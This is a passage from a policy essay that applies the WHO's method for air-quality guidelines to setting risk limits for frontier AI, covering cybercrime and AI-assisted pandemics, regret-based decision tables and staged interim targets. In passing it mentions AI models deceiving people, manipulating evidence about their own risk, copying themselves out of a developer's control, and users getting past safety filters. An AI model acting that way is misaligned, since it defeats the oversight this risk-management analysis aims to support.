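A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For its threshold on new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High biological threshold. Under a 10% rule with a fixed baseline, the first of the five releases would reach the limit and the second would exceed it.

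A fixed baseline is less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model, because withholding the model would not return risk to its 2021 or 2023 level. Companies therefore need to measure both the total risk, to see whether it has become intolerable, and the marginal risk, to see how much one decision would change the total. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. But as long as the reports express the total only as "low" or "very low", it could rise by 61% without changing the rating.

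## Applying the guideline method to an AI capability

The WHO's method needs an exposure that varies from person to person and a harm that researchers can count. Of the harms people fear from AI, common cyber crime fits best, because criminals commit fraud and ransomware attacks every day. A pandemic started by an attacker with help from AI fits worst, because it has never happened. The review questions and ratings below are an original exercise that no health body or AI regulator has endorsed.

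### Two review questions

| Part of the question | Common cyber crime | Pandemic-scale attack |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People and organisations that use the internet | Everyone |
| Exposure | A year in which criminals can use AI that completes hacking tasks of a given difficulty | A year in which would-be attackers can use AI that gives laboratory help of a given quality |
| Comparator | A year with less capable AI | A year with less capable AI |
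| Outcome | Losses from fraud and ransomware | An attack that kills at least a million people |
| Study design | Comparisons of insurance claims, police reports and company records | Laboratory trials and expert forecasts |

For cybercrime, reviewers would ask how much yearly losses rise as criminals' AI becomes able to do harder tasks, and at what task difficulty the rise first becomes measurable. For a pandemic, they would ask the same two questions about the yearly chance of an attack.

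Studies of either question would fail the WHO's inclusion criteria. A cohort study of air pollution links a person's exposure to that same person's death. With AI, the attacker is the one exposed to it but someone else is harmed, so researchers can usually compare only whole countries or whole years. The WHO excluded air pollution studies that had only group data. The pandemic question has a further problem because neither of its study designs measures the outcome. To continue, reviewers would have to accept substitute evidence and rate it lower because it is indirect.

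### Rating the evidence

| Ground | Common cyber crime | Pandemic-scale attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Moderate, for observational evidence | High, for a randomised trial |
| Risk of bias | Down one level | No change |
| Indirect evidence | Down one level | Down two levels |
| Inconsistent results | No change | No change |
| Imprecise estimate | Down one level | Down one level |
| Publication bias | Unknown | Unknown |
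| Grounds for raising | None | None |
| Result | Very low | Very low |

Starting the cyber crime evidence at moderate is generous, because much of it is expert judgement. The rating drops to low for risk of bias because the underlying records are poor. Murray and colleagues report that victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, that criminals disclose mainly their successes, and that different sources give widely different values for the same statistic. The rating then drops to very low because the experts, most of them simulated by an AI model, were judging what benchmark scores imply about losses that nobody had counted. The evidence is also imprecise, since human and simulated estimates could differ more than tenfold, but very low is already the lowest rating.

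A gradient can raise a rating, and the human experts did expect more damage when the AI could solve harder tasks. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage for a harder task, even though they were told that the AI could also do all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suspect that the human experts' figures may have risen steadily partly because they saw all the tasks side by side. These figures are also opinions, so a gradient in them is much weaker evidence than a gradient in actual losses would be.

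The pandemic evidence starts with a higher rating than any of the air pollution evidence because the main laboratory trial with novices was randomised. It then loses two levels for indirectness, because beginners attempting harmless tasks in an equipped laboratory are very different from deaths in a pandemic. It loses a third level because only nine people succeeded. The WHO's adapted rating system includes a sample-size calculation. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

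Both cases therefore stop at step 1, where the WHO normally requires a clear association and at least moderate certainty. The WHO allowed exceptions for borderline results because the pollutants have no known health benefits, but that reason does not apply to AI.

The cyber crime rating could improve if researchers compared crimes that AI makes easier, such as fraudulent emails, with crimes it hardly affects, such as fitting devices to cash machines to copy cards. If losses from the first rose by 30% after a major release and losses from the second by 10%, AI would have increased losses from the first by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 = 1.18), provided nothing else affected the two differently. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on an expert meeting at Oxford, also describes cyber attacks as well suited to numerical limits. AI will probably break into weak systems before well-defended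 ones, so minor harms should appear before major ones, and organisations already report many incidents.

No such improvement is available for the pandemic case. A much larger laboratory trial could fix the imprecision and raise the rating to "low", but the evidence would still be too indirect for a "moderate" rating.

### No clean air to compare with

Suppose better records raise the cyber crime evidence to moderate. At step 2, reviewers would have to find the lowest exposure in the studies, for which the WHO uses the 5th percentile. This works for air because someone in rural Canada breathes much cleaner air than someone in Delhi in the same year.

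New public AI models spread so quickly that nearly all potential victims face the same exposure in any one year, so exposure varies mainly between years. Ten years of records give only ten yearly totals, and their 5th percentile is close to the lowest total, which probably comes from before 2023, when criminals had no very capable AI. A comparison with that year would also reflect every other change since, including changes in policing, remote work and the price of the cryptocurrencies used for ransoms.

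Murray and colleagues address this by estimating a baseline of damage without AI, which stands in for a clean population. A regulator could use such a baseline to judge how much harm has increased. But the WHO chose the 5th percentile so that its value would not extend beyond solid data, and a constructed baseline lacks that protection.

No pandemic-scale attack has occurred at any level of AI capability so far, so researchers cannot identify a lowest level at which harm was observed, however carefully they measure exposure.

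### Counting any increase as relevant

At step 3, the WHO treats any increase in deaths as relevant. The same rule for AI would set the limit at the weakest capability that measurably helps criminals. A translation tool would probably exceed it, because fraudsters can use one to write convincing emails in languages they don't speak. If cyber crime costs $500 billion a year, a tool that increases it by 0.1% causes $500 million in losses. Almost any useful general-purpose AI system would exceed the limit, because the rule includes those losses without subtracting the benefits to honest users.

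The power stations and vehicles that emit air pollution also provide benefits, which governments weigh when they write the law. But engineers can often reduce the harm and keep the benefit, for example by fitting a chimney filter that removes particles without stopping the supply of electricity. By contrast, finding a weakness in software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so limiting an AI's skill removes the benefit too.

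Safeguards can partly serve as the filter. A developer might give verified security teams full use of a model and block the most dangerous requests from everyone else. A limit on how much help an unverified user can get would resemble an emissions limit more closely than a limit on the model's capabilities would, and it would burden honest users less.

A regulator could instead count only increases in losses of more than, say, 2%. This would leave room for useful tools, but somebody would have to defend 2% as a tolerable amount of harm, a judgment the WHO avoided by choosing zero.

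The remaining option is to subtract benefits from harms. Caputo and colleagues think risk managers should eventually consider benefits, but find them even harder to measure than risks. For example, nobody can say how much one AI system improves the chance of curing cancer, or how to compare economic growth with deaths from a terrorist attack. They recommend focusing on harm until measurement improves.

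Subtracting one uncertain quantity from another, or dividing one by the other, also increases the uncertainty. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of an American report on risk assessment, gives an example with two independent quantities. The top of each quantity's 90% range is 37 times the bottom, but for the ratio between them, the top is 165 times the bottom. If one quantity were the harm from an AI model and the other its benefit, a regulator could know a fair amount about each and still not know which was larger.

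### Capability is not a dose

The harm from an AI model can change while the model stays the same, whereas ten micrograms of fine particles do roughly the same damage this year as last. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of a skilled new criminal group and a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. Either could suddenly move a released model into a higher risk category. New software built around an old model can also make it more capable than it was when testers examined it.

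Defences can change the result in the other direction. Suppose AI increases the number of successful attacks by 40%, but defenders who also use AI stop a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded:

1.4 × 2/3 = 0.93

Losses would then be 7% below the level without AI, even though the attackers' AI was just as capable. Murray and colleagues left such improvements out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may hold for the first months after a release but not a year later, so a curve from one period could mislead regulators in the next.

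The curve might also have a sharp bend. The simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks and thought attackers would become much more powerful once AI could overcome them. For attacks on large infrastructure, they thought the best AI of 2025 could not help meaningfully with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. If they are right, harm stays nearly flat as capability rises and then climbs steeply. The WHO can reasonably fit a straight line to its particle data, but a straight line fitted to the flat part of this curve would make the next model look much safer than it is.

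A regulator can deal with some of this by attaching conditions to a limit. A limit such as "this level of hacking ability, with these safeguards, against the defences of 2026" means much more than a benchmark score alone, and it stops applying when any of those conditions change.

### The missing number

The most serious objection to using the WHO's method for AI is that it gives no number where the evidence is weakest, and the evidence is weakest for AI's worst risks. The WHO set no guideline value for ultrafine particles, but limits on other particles still offer some protection because people almost always breathe the two together. There is no limit on a related risk that would protect people from a pandemic-scale attack in the same way.

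Scientific progress alone will not close this gap. The WHO is confident about fine particles because they have killed enough people for researchers to measure the effect. Its reviewers pooled results only when they had at least three studies, and comparable confidence about AI-assisted pandemics would require several such pandemics. A regulator who waited for that much evidence could set firm limits only on harms that society can survive and learn from, which would leave out the harms it most needs to prevent.

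Leaving out the number is also risky, because developers may treat the lack of a limit as permission. Officials may also struggle to use the evidence without a limit, as they did with the WHO's 2000 curve for particles.

Some evidence also suggests that uncertainty about a danger point undermines cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players have to contribute to a common fund to prevent a catastrophe. Contributions collapse when players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. A published limit might help AI developers coordinate, because each could see when the others were supposed to act. But they would still face the players' uncertainty about where the real danger begins.

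### Conditional limits

One reply to the objection is that the WHO allowed a conditional value as a precaution against severe harm from widespread exposure. A pandemic-scale attack would cause severe harm, and exposure would be widespread because almost anyone could catch the disease.

This justifies setting a limit, but WHO describes only when experts might make a conditional recommendation and does not explain how they would find the value. They would still lack a lowest exposure level to start from. The closest example is the precautionary sulphur dioxide value that WHO set in 2005 and later doubled.

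For AI, a panel could set the conditional limit at the weakest ability for which it can no longer rule out serious help to an attacker. Some developers have already added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out such help. The panel should publish how confident it must be to rule this out, because requiring 99% confidence leads to a much stricter limit than requiring 80%.

### Good practice without a limit

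Good practice statements avoid the problem by recommending actions. WHO can base them on ethical principles, human rights conventions and the existing practices of reputable institutions, as well as on health studies. Much AI safety advice has this kind of support. For instance, Caputo and colleagues suggest that some protections may be worth requiring whatever they cost, such as security against the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Even without knowing the probability of a pandemic, people can see that criminals should not have an unguarded copy of a dangerous model.

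Good practice recommendations set no limit on risk, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that is too dangerous. The WHO's statement on ultrafine particles partly addresses this by describing some concentrations as high, to help officials set priorities. An AI regulator could similarly label certain test results as high and start by examining the models that produced them, without claiming that other models are safe.

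Some practices are strict enough to act as limits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that each combines fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention the safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI version might require that no single broken safeguard lets a novice get complete instructions for a weapon. A developer could test this by switching off the safeguards one at a time.

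Such a test can reveal failures, but it cannot prove that a system will always pass. Engineers can offer firm guarantees for a reactor because they designed its parts and know how the parts work together. Developers don't fully understand how the AI models they train produce answers, so *The Role of Risk Modeling* calls for research into AI systems with provable properties.

### Limits that tighten with ignorance

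Toxicologists use an uncertainty factor to make a limit stricter when studies are missing. Caputo and colleagues propose a similar safety buffer for AI that grows with the possible measurement error. They would also require larger buffers for more dangerous models, and stronger evidence before a developer could shrink one.

Suppose a regulator thinks a model becomes dangerous when it solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems. If testers might underestimate its ability by ten percentage points, the limit would be a measured score of 50%. If they might underestimate it by 25 points, the limit would be 35%. The developer could raise its limit by paying for more accurate tests.

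This answers only part of the objection. A buffer allows for errors in the score, but the regulator still has to explain why danger begins at 60%, and that depends on the missing link between capability and harm. A developer also cannot resolve every doubt by paying for research, because nobody can run a trial of a pandemic the way a chemical company can commission a longer study of rats. If every remaining doubt tightened the limit, it would fall towards zero and stay there.

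Buffers are therefore most useful for gaps in knowledge that a study could fill, such as how often users get past a model's filters. Together with strict good practice, they could give a limit on pandemic risk some basis, though it would not be derived as completely as the limit for fine particles.

### Choosing a limit across scenarios

Planners can also choose between options without first agreeing on how likely each future is. In robust decision making, they list the options and many plausible futures that differ in whatever the experts dispute. They use a computer to calculate how each option would turn out in each future. They then look for the conditions in which an option fails, change the option to work better in those conditions, and run the test again. Mengesha contrasts this with planning from a single forecast, which leads to gridlock if the parties reject the forecast and to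 overconfidence if they accept it.

The invented figures below illustrate the principle with three futures, though a real analysis would cover hundreds or thousands. They are for a model that would speed up medical research but might also help someone start a pandemic. Each figure is the lives saved each year minus expected deaths from attacks, in thousands.

| Option | Attackers mainly lack materials | Attackers mainly lack knowledge, and filters stop 95% of attacks | Attackers mainly lack knowledge, and filters stop 80% of attacks |
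|---|---|---|---|
| Release without filters | +10 | −50 | −50 |
| Release with filters | +8 | +5 | −4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without filters, the model saves 10,000 lives a year. If knowledge is what attackers lack, it also causes 60,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 0.6% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. Filters hinder some research, so the filtered model saves 8,000 lives a year. If the filters stop 80% of attacks, 12,000 expected deaths remain, for a net loss of 4,000 lives a year.

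*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a work on models that combine the economy and the climate, describes two rules for choosing from such a table. Under the max-min rule, the planner picks the option with the best worst case. Here the planner would withhold the AI model, because the worst result of withholding it is zero. The work describes this rule as often too conservative.

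The other rule uses regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. The planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 55 for releasing without filters, 10 for withholding, and 4 for releasing with filters, so the planner releases with filters. In 2012 Iverson applied this rule to climate policy, where experts disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how much damage warming causes.

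The regulator can also use the table to set a limit. Releasing with filters has less regret than withholding if the filters stop more than 70% of attacks in the worst scenario. At exactly 70%, the filtered model would cause 18,000 expected deaths and save 8,000 lives, so its regret would be 10, the same as for withholding. The regulator could therefore require the developer to show that its filters stop more than 70% of attacks, plus a buffer in case the tests are weak. This limit applies to safeguards, which testers can at least partly measure, rather than to the probability of a pandemic.

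The 70% figure depends on the scenarios chosen. If the possible pandemic were ten times as deadly, the filters would have to stop more than 97% of attacks. If planners added a scenario in which the model saves 100,000 lives a year by speeding up vaccine development, the largest regret from withholding it would rise from 10 to 100. A company and its critics would probably argue about which scenarios to include. The National Academies also point out that analysts who compare scenarios tend to leave out what they know about how likely each one is, so a far-fetched scenario can decide the outcome.

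Robust decision making also requires a value judgement. A regulator who follows the regret rule here accepts a possible 4,000 net deaths a year to save lives in the other scenarios. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a pandemic risk for any benefit would reject the table's arithmetic altogether. But anyone can see this choice in the table and dispute it, whereas a single probability might have hidden it.

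### How much analysis a decision needs

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of detail, from 0 to 5. At level 0, analysts identify the hazards and the ways a system could fail. Level 1 adds the worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound and level 3 a best estimate. At level 4, analysts draw a curve that gives the probability of each amount of harm. At level 5, they draw several such curves to show how much the answer depends on what they do not know.

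Murray and colleagues come close to level 4 for cyber crime. They combine the experts' estimates into one distribution of yearly losses, and could approach level 5 by showing a separate distribution for each expert. For a pandemic-scale attack, a best estimate is of little use when experts' forecasts differ by a factor of hundreds. A regulator would learn more from a plausible upper bound and a careful list of the ways safeguards could fail.

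A higher level of analysis is not always better, because people may remain exposed to the hazard while the analysts work. The National Academies recommend stopping once a simple analysis shows that one option is clearly best, and continuing only if the choice is unclear and a mistake would be serious.

In the table above, releasing with filters leads to at most 2,000 more deaths than releasing without them in one scenario, and at least 46,000 fewer in the other two. A rough upper bound would be enough to support filters, unless the regulator was nearly certain that attackers lack materials. The choice between a filtered release and withholding the model is closer and depends on how well the filters work. Further research should therefore test the filters before refining the estimated probability of a pandemic.

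### Use in AI policy so far

Nobody appears to have used robust decision making to set a limit for frontier AI. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022), by Popper of RAND, sets out a national security policy process based on the method. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* reported finding no computer modelling of this kind in AI governance, although suitable software exists.

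Some related techniques are simpler. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and expects many proposals to fail this test. Girven describes Infinite Potential, a set of simulations in which officials can rehearse AI crises and see where experts' intuitions differ. Both methods can expose a bad assumption, but a handful of stories cannot show how strict a limit should be.

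Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to scenarios such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and an organisation that failed to act when the trigger in its plan occurred could forfeit a bond. The registry would prepare society for a failure of prevention, which a limit alone does not do. Mengesha does not calculate how any particular limit would perform.

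### What transfers in each case

For common cyber crime, most of the WHO's derivation could transfer once the records improve. Reviewers could keep the structured question and the published rating. As in step 5, they could work out separate limits for fraud, ransomware and other crimes and adopt the strictest. They would have to use an estimated baseline instead of the 5th percentile, and a stated amount of tolerable loss instead of the rule that any increase counts. The result would be a risk tolerance level, because it would include a decision about how much harm to accept. They would also need to repeat step 7, the search for newer evidence, with each major generation of models and whenever defences changed substantially.

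For a pandemic-scale attack, reviewers could use the question and the rating to explain publicly why the evidence supports no number. They could not use steps 2 to 4, which turn studies into a value. A limit would have to come from scenarios, strict safeguard rules, and buffers for weak tests. Caputo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for risks that nobody can quantify, with a full catastrophe as the highest risk tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. In a lower tier, an attacker might follow an AI model's instructions correctly but fail to obtain the materials.

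Reviewers would also have to assess more of the evidence on causation themselves. The WHO's experts relied on other health bodies' judgements of causation when they chose which harms to review, and checked those judgements again at step 8. There is no settled judgement for AI and pandemics, because experts dispute whether attackers lack knowledge or materials. Reviewers should start with that question, since the answer determines which capabilities are worth limiting.

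## Interim targets for frontier AI

A country that adopts the WHO's interim targets starts with air dirtier than its first target and cleans it in steps. AI models, by contrast, become more capable with each generation. If a regulator copied the approach used for fine particles and let models solve up to 80% of a set of hacking tasks this year, 60% next year and 40% the year after, developers would have to make their best models steadily worse. They also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Limits that rose with the technology, from 40% to 60% to 80%, would permit more capability at each step, which would add danger unless something else improved at the same time.

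Even an interim target that limits risk instead of capability can allow risk to rise. A country uses an interim air-quality target only if its air is worse than the target, so reaching it is always an improvement. An AI regulator, however, could easily set the first target above the current risk. Suppose today's models carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe a year, and the regulator sets a ceiling of 1% because that sounds achievable. Developers could then increase the risk fivefold and still comply. The first target therefore has to be at or below today's level of risk, but estimates of that level vary enormously.

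OpenAI's leaders want a limit on capability that loosens over time. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. It makes sense to tie each increase to evidence of safety, but tying it to human ability is riskier. People may become more capable mainly by using AI, in which case improvements in AI would themselves raise the limit.

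### What could move in steps

Regulators could instead tighten, in stages, the limit on residual risk, the required safeguards, or the standard of evidence that a developer must meet.

A limit on residual risk that tightens over time is the closest match to the WHO's interim targets, because residual risk can fall while capability rises. It also lets developers choose how to meet each target, an approach Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget. In their hypothetical example, a new safeguard costs $500,000 and cuts the dangerous help users can get from a model by 10%. The developer could buy that safeguard or a cheaper combination, as long as total risk stayed within the budget. But nobody can currently tell whether a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.5% or 0.1%, so there would be no way to check whether a developer had moved from one target to the next.

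Nuclear regulators make a similar ceiling easier to check by also limiting an event that occurs earlier in an accident. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large release of radiation below one in a million. An AI regulator could limit how many times a year someone gets past all of a model's filters, and lower that limit in steps, for example from 100 to 20 to 5. It could check such a limit within months. However, the count would depend on how hard the company looked for these failures, and the regulator would still have to judge how often they lead to disaster.

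Required safeguards are easier to test, but they have to keep up with models' capabilities. In the invented example below, the harm a model would cause without filters doubles every year. Filters that stop 80% of attacks in the first year leave 20 units of harm.

| Year | Harm without filters | Attacks to stop to keep harm at 20 | Attacks to stop to halve harm each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
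| 2 | 200 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 400 | 95% | 98.75% |

A developer could strengthen its safeguards so that they remove 80% of the risk, then 90%, then 95%, and the public would still be no safer if the risk without safeguards doubled at each step. A regulator who phases in safeguards therefore needs to estimate how fast that risk is growing, and should publish the estimate next to each step.

The standard of evidence can rise without such an estimate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already contains a version of this for sabotage by AI systems. When the risk is merely plausible, a developer's case may be simple and rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need to monitor its models, restrict their access and show that they do not tend to deceive people. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment,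 the developer must also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

A regulator could also phase in independent checks of the developer's case. At first the developer might publish its own tests, then outside testers would have to repeat them, and later the testers would work inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators of this kind, and Amodei wants a law to require them. Better evidence makes a developer less likely to release a dangerous model by mistake, though it does not by itself make the model safer.

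Safeguards and evidence are the best candidates for interim targets for now, because regulators can check both. Each target should still come with an estimate of the remaining risk, however rough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a good reason for this when it criticizes one developer's framework for promising "acceptable" risk without defining it. The science of assessing AI risk may be immature, but the company will operate with some risk tolerance anyway, so it would do better to state it.

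### Proposals for interim limits

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed interim thresholds in *AI risk thresholds*, published before the 2025 AI summit in Paris. It recommended that governments agree on a few warning signs, such as a model's ability to help make biological agents, copy itself, or change and improve its own code, and combine these with an upper limit on the computing power used in training. Experts would turn the descriptions into numerical limits where they could, and the international AI summits would revise the thresholds regularly until a permanent body took over. The think tank argued that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none, and that regulators of radiology and food safety already rely on expert consensus where data are scarce.

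CFG's thresholds are interim only in the sense of being provisional. The WHO's interim targets for fine particles lead to a set guideline value of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, whereas CFG's thresholds are a first attempt to find out where the limit should be. Governments could adopt them sooner because they are provisional, but a company could not use them to plan for a stricter limit in three years' time.

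A fixed limit on computing power also becomes looser as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ training calculations as a sign that a model may pose systemic risks. If better algorithms triple what developers can achieve with the same computing power each year, as in an example Anthropic uses, then after two years a model trained just under that limit would be as capable as one that originally needed nine times as much computing power. To keep the limit at the same level of capability, the regulator would have to divide it by three every year.

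Caputo and colleagues describe an expert meeting at Oxford that produced a tiered approach to risk. Their example has four tiers, from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", based on both the probability and the severity of harm. For instance, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers would assign a model to a preliminary tier before training, using forecasts based on its computing power and data, then test it during training, after training and after release. If safeguards could not bring the model down to an acceptable tier, the developer would not release it.

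These tiers classify models at one point in time. They would become interim targets only if the boundaries moved on a schedule, for example if a 1% chance of serious harm were acceptable until 2028 and 0.5% after that. The memo recommends updating requirements as safety techniques improve, and a regulator could set dates for those updates.

The most concrete stepped limit now in use is on the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*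 (2026). In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

This has the basic form of an interim target. The company can meet the looser value now, the stricter value is public, and both use a unit anyone can understand. A waiting period also avoids the direction problem, because it can lengthen while capability rises. But Anthropic has not linked either figure to an amount of risk, so nobody can say how much the public gains from extending the wait from 14 days to 60.

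In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI starts to improve itself, six more generations of models would follow before it reached the level he fears most. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait might leave time to discover a problem and respond to it, but a delay helps only if researchers use it well and can stop the next step when they find something wrong.

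### Anthropic's two columns as a ladder

Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do alone, which resembles an interim target, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which resembles a guideline value. Anthropic calls the industry-wide recommendations its "north star" for planning.

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendations for two of the four thresholds, those on known types of chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage, although it does not guarantee this. The gap between its recommendations and its own commitments is larger for new types of these weapons and for automated research. There, the recommendations would probably require security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which Anthropic does not promise unless its competitors have such security or Anthropic has a clear lead.

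The dependence on competitors is an important difference from air pollution. A city that cleans its air saves lives even if the next city does nothing, but if one AI developer improves its security while its rivals do not, criminals can still steal from the rivals. Williams and Freund point out that this dependence also changed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it begins with weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if competitors do. Interim targets that work this way could leave every company at the least strict target, waiting for the others to move first.

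Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets dates for some of the company's own work. Its goals include automated investigations of cyber attacks and central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and a broad set of security improvements by 1 July. The roadmap gives no date for meeting the industry-wide recommendations, which are equivalent to the guideline value.

Anthropic's record on these dates is mixed so far. Its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording of each goal, so outsiders can check. The company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters almost three months early. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic moved the deadline for planning an extremely secure research environment from May to September because it had prioritized other security work. Eighteen days after the target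 date, it retired a goal on checking its models' values, having completed much of the work but tested its own safety arguments less than it intended.

The dates may also be too late. In October, Anthropic thought AI could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of the roadmap's goals by then. In November, it told securities regulators that it had already met its threshold for automated research, ahead of the January and July deadlines. Fixed dates make sense for air pollution, which changes slowly, but AI deadlines should fall on a set date or when the capability arrives, whichever comes first.

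The policy also gives no figure for how much safer the world would be if Anthropic moved from the first column to the second, whereas officials can look up how many deaths each of the WHO's steps prevents. Because Anthropic wrote both columns, it chose both the goal and the pace. The company partly accepts this criticism, since it thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

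Two changes would make the policy more like a series of steps. The first is for Anthropic to restore its promise to define the tests for the next level of safeguards before it builds models that need the current level. It dropped this promise in March 2025, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups. That may be true, but a developer can prepare for the next step only if it knows roughly what that step is. The second is to add earlier, more measurable thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, which Anthropic suggests may be sensible.

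### What it costs to start with a loose limit

Suppose a regulator limits the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to 1% for two years, then 0.5% for two years and 0.1% for two more. If developers use all of the risk they are allowed, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the six years is:

1 − (0.99² × 0.995² × 0.999²) = 3.2%

If the strictest limit applied from the start, the cumulative risk would be 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but they show how much that risk depends on the early steps.

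| Yearly limit | Chance of catastrophe over six years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 0.6% |
| 1% for one year, 0.5% for one year, then 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% for two years each | 3.2% |
| 1% throughout | 5.9% |

Almost two thirds of the risk in the two-year schedule comes from the first step. Shortening the first two steps to a year each removes more risk than any further tightening of the last step could. The table also shows why a first step must not become permanent. China kept its limit for fine particles unchanged for 14 years, and a 1% ceiling that lasted that long would allow a 13% chance of catastrophe.

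Delay in reducing air pollution also kills people. Those who die while their country is at 35 micrograms do not benefit when it reaches 25. But the country survives, officials can count the deaths and correct the policy, and everyone still alive gets the cleaner air. Behrens and Özcan describe the possible harm from advanced AI as irreversible, large and hard to predict. If a catastrophe destroyed a society in the first year, the stricter limits planned for later years would protect nobody there. There would also be no gradual rise in deaths to warn officials that the first limit was too loose.

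The main argument for staging is that companies and governments will ignore a limit they cannot reach. The WHO introduced its interim targets for this reason. Suppose that developers would ignore a limit of 0.1% and carry on at 1% a year, but would obey the staged limits. Let *p* be the chance that they would obey the strict limit after all. The two policies are equally risky when:

*p* × 0.6% + (1 − *p*) × 5.9% = 3.2%

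This gives a *p* of about 51%. A regulator who thinks developers are more likely than that to obey should impose the strict limit immediately. If developers who ignored the limit would run a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, *p* rises to about 76%. The case for staging is therefore strongest where unregulated development would be very dangerous and enforcement is weak. It is weaker if developers would also ignore the later steps, since the calculation assumes they obey every step.

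"Unreachable" also means something different for AI, because a developer could decide not to train its next model, whereas no government could clean Delhi's air by next month. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If he is right, the obstacle is competition, and the regulator should ask which limits developers could meet if their competitors had to meet them too. Those limits may be much stricter than any developer would accept alone.

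### Expiry dates, triggers and a rule against late changes

An AI limit has to change much faster than an air quality guideline. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI policies should be provisional from the start, with procedures for revising and undoing them. It also warns that early measures can lock a technology into a course that is hard to correct with later rules. Releasing a model's weights is common and may be impossible to undo once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. An interim limit for downloadable models should therefore be as strict as the final one.

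Each step should have an expiry date, after which the next, stricter step applies automatically. If the rule lapsed instead, companies that disliked it could escape it by delaying its replacement. Under China's new standard for fine particles, the limit falls from 30 to 25 micrograms after 2030 unless the government intervenes. Nuclear licences are another model. Behrens and Özcan report that French operators must regularly submit new safety reviews and have their licences extended, so the operator has to make the case for continuing. A year is probably long enough for an AI step, because the laboratory trial with biology novices was partly out of date within 18 months.

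Risks can change a lot within a year, so regulators also need triggers that change the limit sooner. They could tighten it if a model passes a named test, if they discover that a safeguard was switched off, or if independent testers find a reliable way past the filters. They could loosen it if better studies show that the danger is smaller than they thought, or if society's defences improve. The WHO doubled its daily value for sulphur dioxide after a new calculation, and a procedure for AI should allow similar corrections.

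A competitor's behaviour should not count as evidence of this kind, although both Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for it. A rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model less dangerous, but it may change what the company can achieve by holding back.

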